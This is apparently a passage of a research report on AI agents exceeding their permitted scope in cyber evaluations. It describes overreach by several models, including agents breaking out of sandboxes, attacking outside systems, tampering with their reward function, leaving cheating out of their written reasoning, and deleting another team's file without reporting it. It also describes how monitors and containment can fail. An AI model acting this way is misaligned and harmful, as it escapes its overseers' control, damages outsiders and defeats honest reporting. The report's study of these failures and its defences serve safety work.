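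An impact penalty has one advantage over a threat of failure, which is that it can make leaving the scope worse for the agent than stopping. But it would equally deter an assigned break-in that caused as much change and was as unlikely to succeed.

### Network limits and live monitoring

A stated scope works only if the agent follows it. After its own incident, AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. All three organizations have since announced technical limits, along with checks for the broken tasks that preceded much of the overreach.

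| Change | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Evaluators must justify it | None by default, with a check before every evaluation | None for high-risk work, apart from a cached service for specific needs |
| Isolation | Finer network controls inside cyber ranges | A hardened sandbox that the tested model first tries to escape, under supervision | Virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls |
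| Live monitoring | Flags or blocks actions outside the scope | Blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Reads agents' reasoning and actions, and alerts staff who can stop the run |
| Broken tasks | Checks that the intended route works | Evaluators confirm that each challenge is solvable | Training rewards agents for recognizing a broken task |

A sealed network would probably have prevented the Anthropic and AISI incidents, because the agents in both used an open connection. The Hugging Face incident is a harder case, because the agents got around OpenAI's network limits by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's new design is meant to keep such a failure in any single part from opening a path to the internet.

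There is little direct evidence yet on how well the new limits hold. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach something outside. It did find configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Those evaluations predate the new measures, so the search is only weak evidence of how well the measures work.

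The evidence for monitoring is stronger, but it comes from tests on a past incident. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, a second model that reviews risky commands would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour using its knowledge of the incident, so they could perform worse on a new kind of overreach.

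Monitoring also depends on people acting on alerts. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false.

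Monitors that rely on the agent's reasoning can also miss cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action. When researchers asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to monitor actions and network activity as well as reasoning, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise.

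A monitor that is given the scope can take permission into account, unlike relative reachability and AUP. In the reward template, it resembles a measure of change that is zero inside the scope and prohibitively large outside it. The result depends on how well the evaluators have specified the scope, regardless of the amount of change. Network limits are closer in purpose to AUP, since they keep the agent's abilities small. They restrict what the agent can reach, so nobody has to estimate a penalty or choose a weight.

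### Training against overreach

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it attributed its incidents and AISI's to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and recklessness, which is a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Järviniemi and colleagues also found motivated reasoning in Mythos 5. Anthropic suspects that training tasks that a model can cheat on, or can solve only by cheating, contribute to both problems.

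Anthropic tested part of this explanation by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. It then placed the model in simulated scenarios that drew on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, with another language model supplying the results of its commands. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack internal and outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

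This experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce overreach, since it compares the same model before and after the training. It is weaker evidence that removing tasks that reward cheating prevents overreach. Anthropic had been filtering its training environments for more than a year and still had the July incidents, though it says the filtering was imperfect. During a freeze of about a month that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as cheating opportunities, broken tasks and configuration errors. Its human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

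OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward the agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Otherwise, an agent with a blocked task would get no reward for stopping.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving the scope has a one-in-fifty chance of producing a flag worth 1, and that correctly reporting a broken task earns 0.1. Leaving is then worth 0.02 on average. Reporting is worth 0.05 if the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the task is broken, but only 0.01 if it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, in which case leaving is again more attractive. By this reasoning, the reward for reporting would help with tasks that look broken but not with ones that are merely very hard. Unlike an impact penalty, it would not reduce what the agent earns for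 a successful assigned break-in.

OpenAI also plans to use models to evaluate behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, so that training discourages unsafe actions. This is the announced change closest in form to an impact penalty, because a poor evaluation can lower the agent's reward. But the evaluating model can check directly whether an action was permitted, if it is given the agent's permissions, and doesn't have to measure how much the world has changed from a baseline. OpenAI did not report how well this or the reward for stopping works.

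Any penalty based on detection can teach an agent to avoid detection. When Anthropic adapted its live monitoring classifier for use in training, it modified the classifier so that the model would have no incentive to evade it. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on a model's written reasoning, because that could teach the model to hide its thinking, but in the spring of 2026 it found that it had accidentally done so in some runs. An impact penalty used in training would require similar care if it relied on the agent's own account of its actions.

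### Cheating rates in late 2026

AISI's study of cheating included the kind of task in which the incidents occurred. In its cyber tests, models must find a flag within a defined scope and under stated rules, and AISI counts any attempt to go outside the scope or break the rules as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs per model. AISI treats its figures as lower limits because the language model that checked the runs may have missed some attempts.

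More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. AISI infers from this that training details matter as well as ability. In one case, a configuration error had again made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

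Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, published results for newer models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

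The rates differ greatly. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists all of them except the one for Gemini 4 Neon, which comes from Gray Swan's page.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

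At least one of Gray Swan's scenarios involves a side effect much like those in the early papers on impact penalties. According to Faisal, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. Relative reachability would penalize the deletion, though only lightly if the other team could easily rebuild the file.

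The low rates show that some current models rarely cheat on these tasks, but they don't show why, because the developers changed many things between models and Gray Swan did not test the same model with and without a particular kind of training. The rates also may not carry over to intrusion. Opus 5.5 cheated in about one run in 25 on Gray Swan's tasks but never attacked an outsider in the simulated security challenges of Järviniemi and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of Gray Swan's best-scoring model, attacked an outsider in 32 per cent of its runs on those challenges.

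### Impact ideas in developers' principles

Developers also write down how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets the goal that models should not cause harm on their own and should act in line with the company's Constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident are more specific about impact. The company wants its models to learn early in training why it is dangerous to destroy things, enter systems without permission or harm outsiders in other ways. It is also building training tasks that teach models to keep to their original task and permissions, even when they find new tools or exposed credentials.

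These aims overlap with the formal penalties, since relative reachability penalizes destruction and AUP penalizes new access. But OpenAI wants the agent not to use a password without permission, whereas AUP penalizes finding one at all. OpenAI's aim is closer to what a security tester needs, because a tester may have to collect passwords on the client's network.

A written principle can refer to permission, ownership and harm to other people without defining them mathematically. It also doesn't need a list of auxiliary goals or a description of every state. But it usually doesn't specify how much task success the agent should give up to avoid a given harm, which λ sets in an impact penalty. The model has to judge that itself, based on its training.

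Training in such principles did not prevent the incidents. The Claude models in Anthropic's July account had their usual safety training, and Wijk and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Sol was a publicly released model, not one trained only to be helpful. OpenAI says its test lacked its cyber safeguards, production system prompts and automatic review of commands, but these are separate from a model's training. Some of the agents also recognized the relevant principle, but Mythos 5 reasoned its way out of following it before publishing its package, and an agent attacking Hugging Face put its goal ahead of it.

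These are close to the two alignment problems that Anthropic identified, recklessness and motivated reasoning. A reckless agent gives harm to the rest of the world too little weight against the task, which a higher λ is meant to correct. Motivated reasoning distorts the agent's beliefs about what is real, so a penalty calculated from those beliefs could be too low at any λ.
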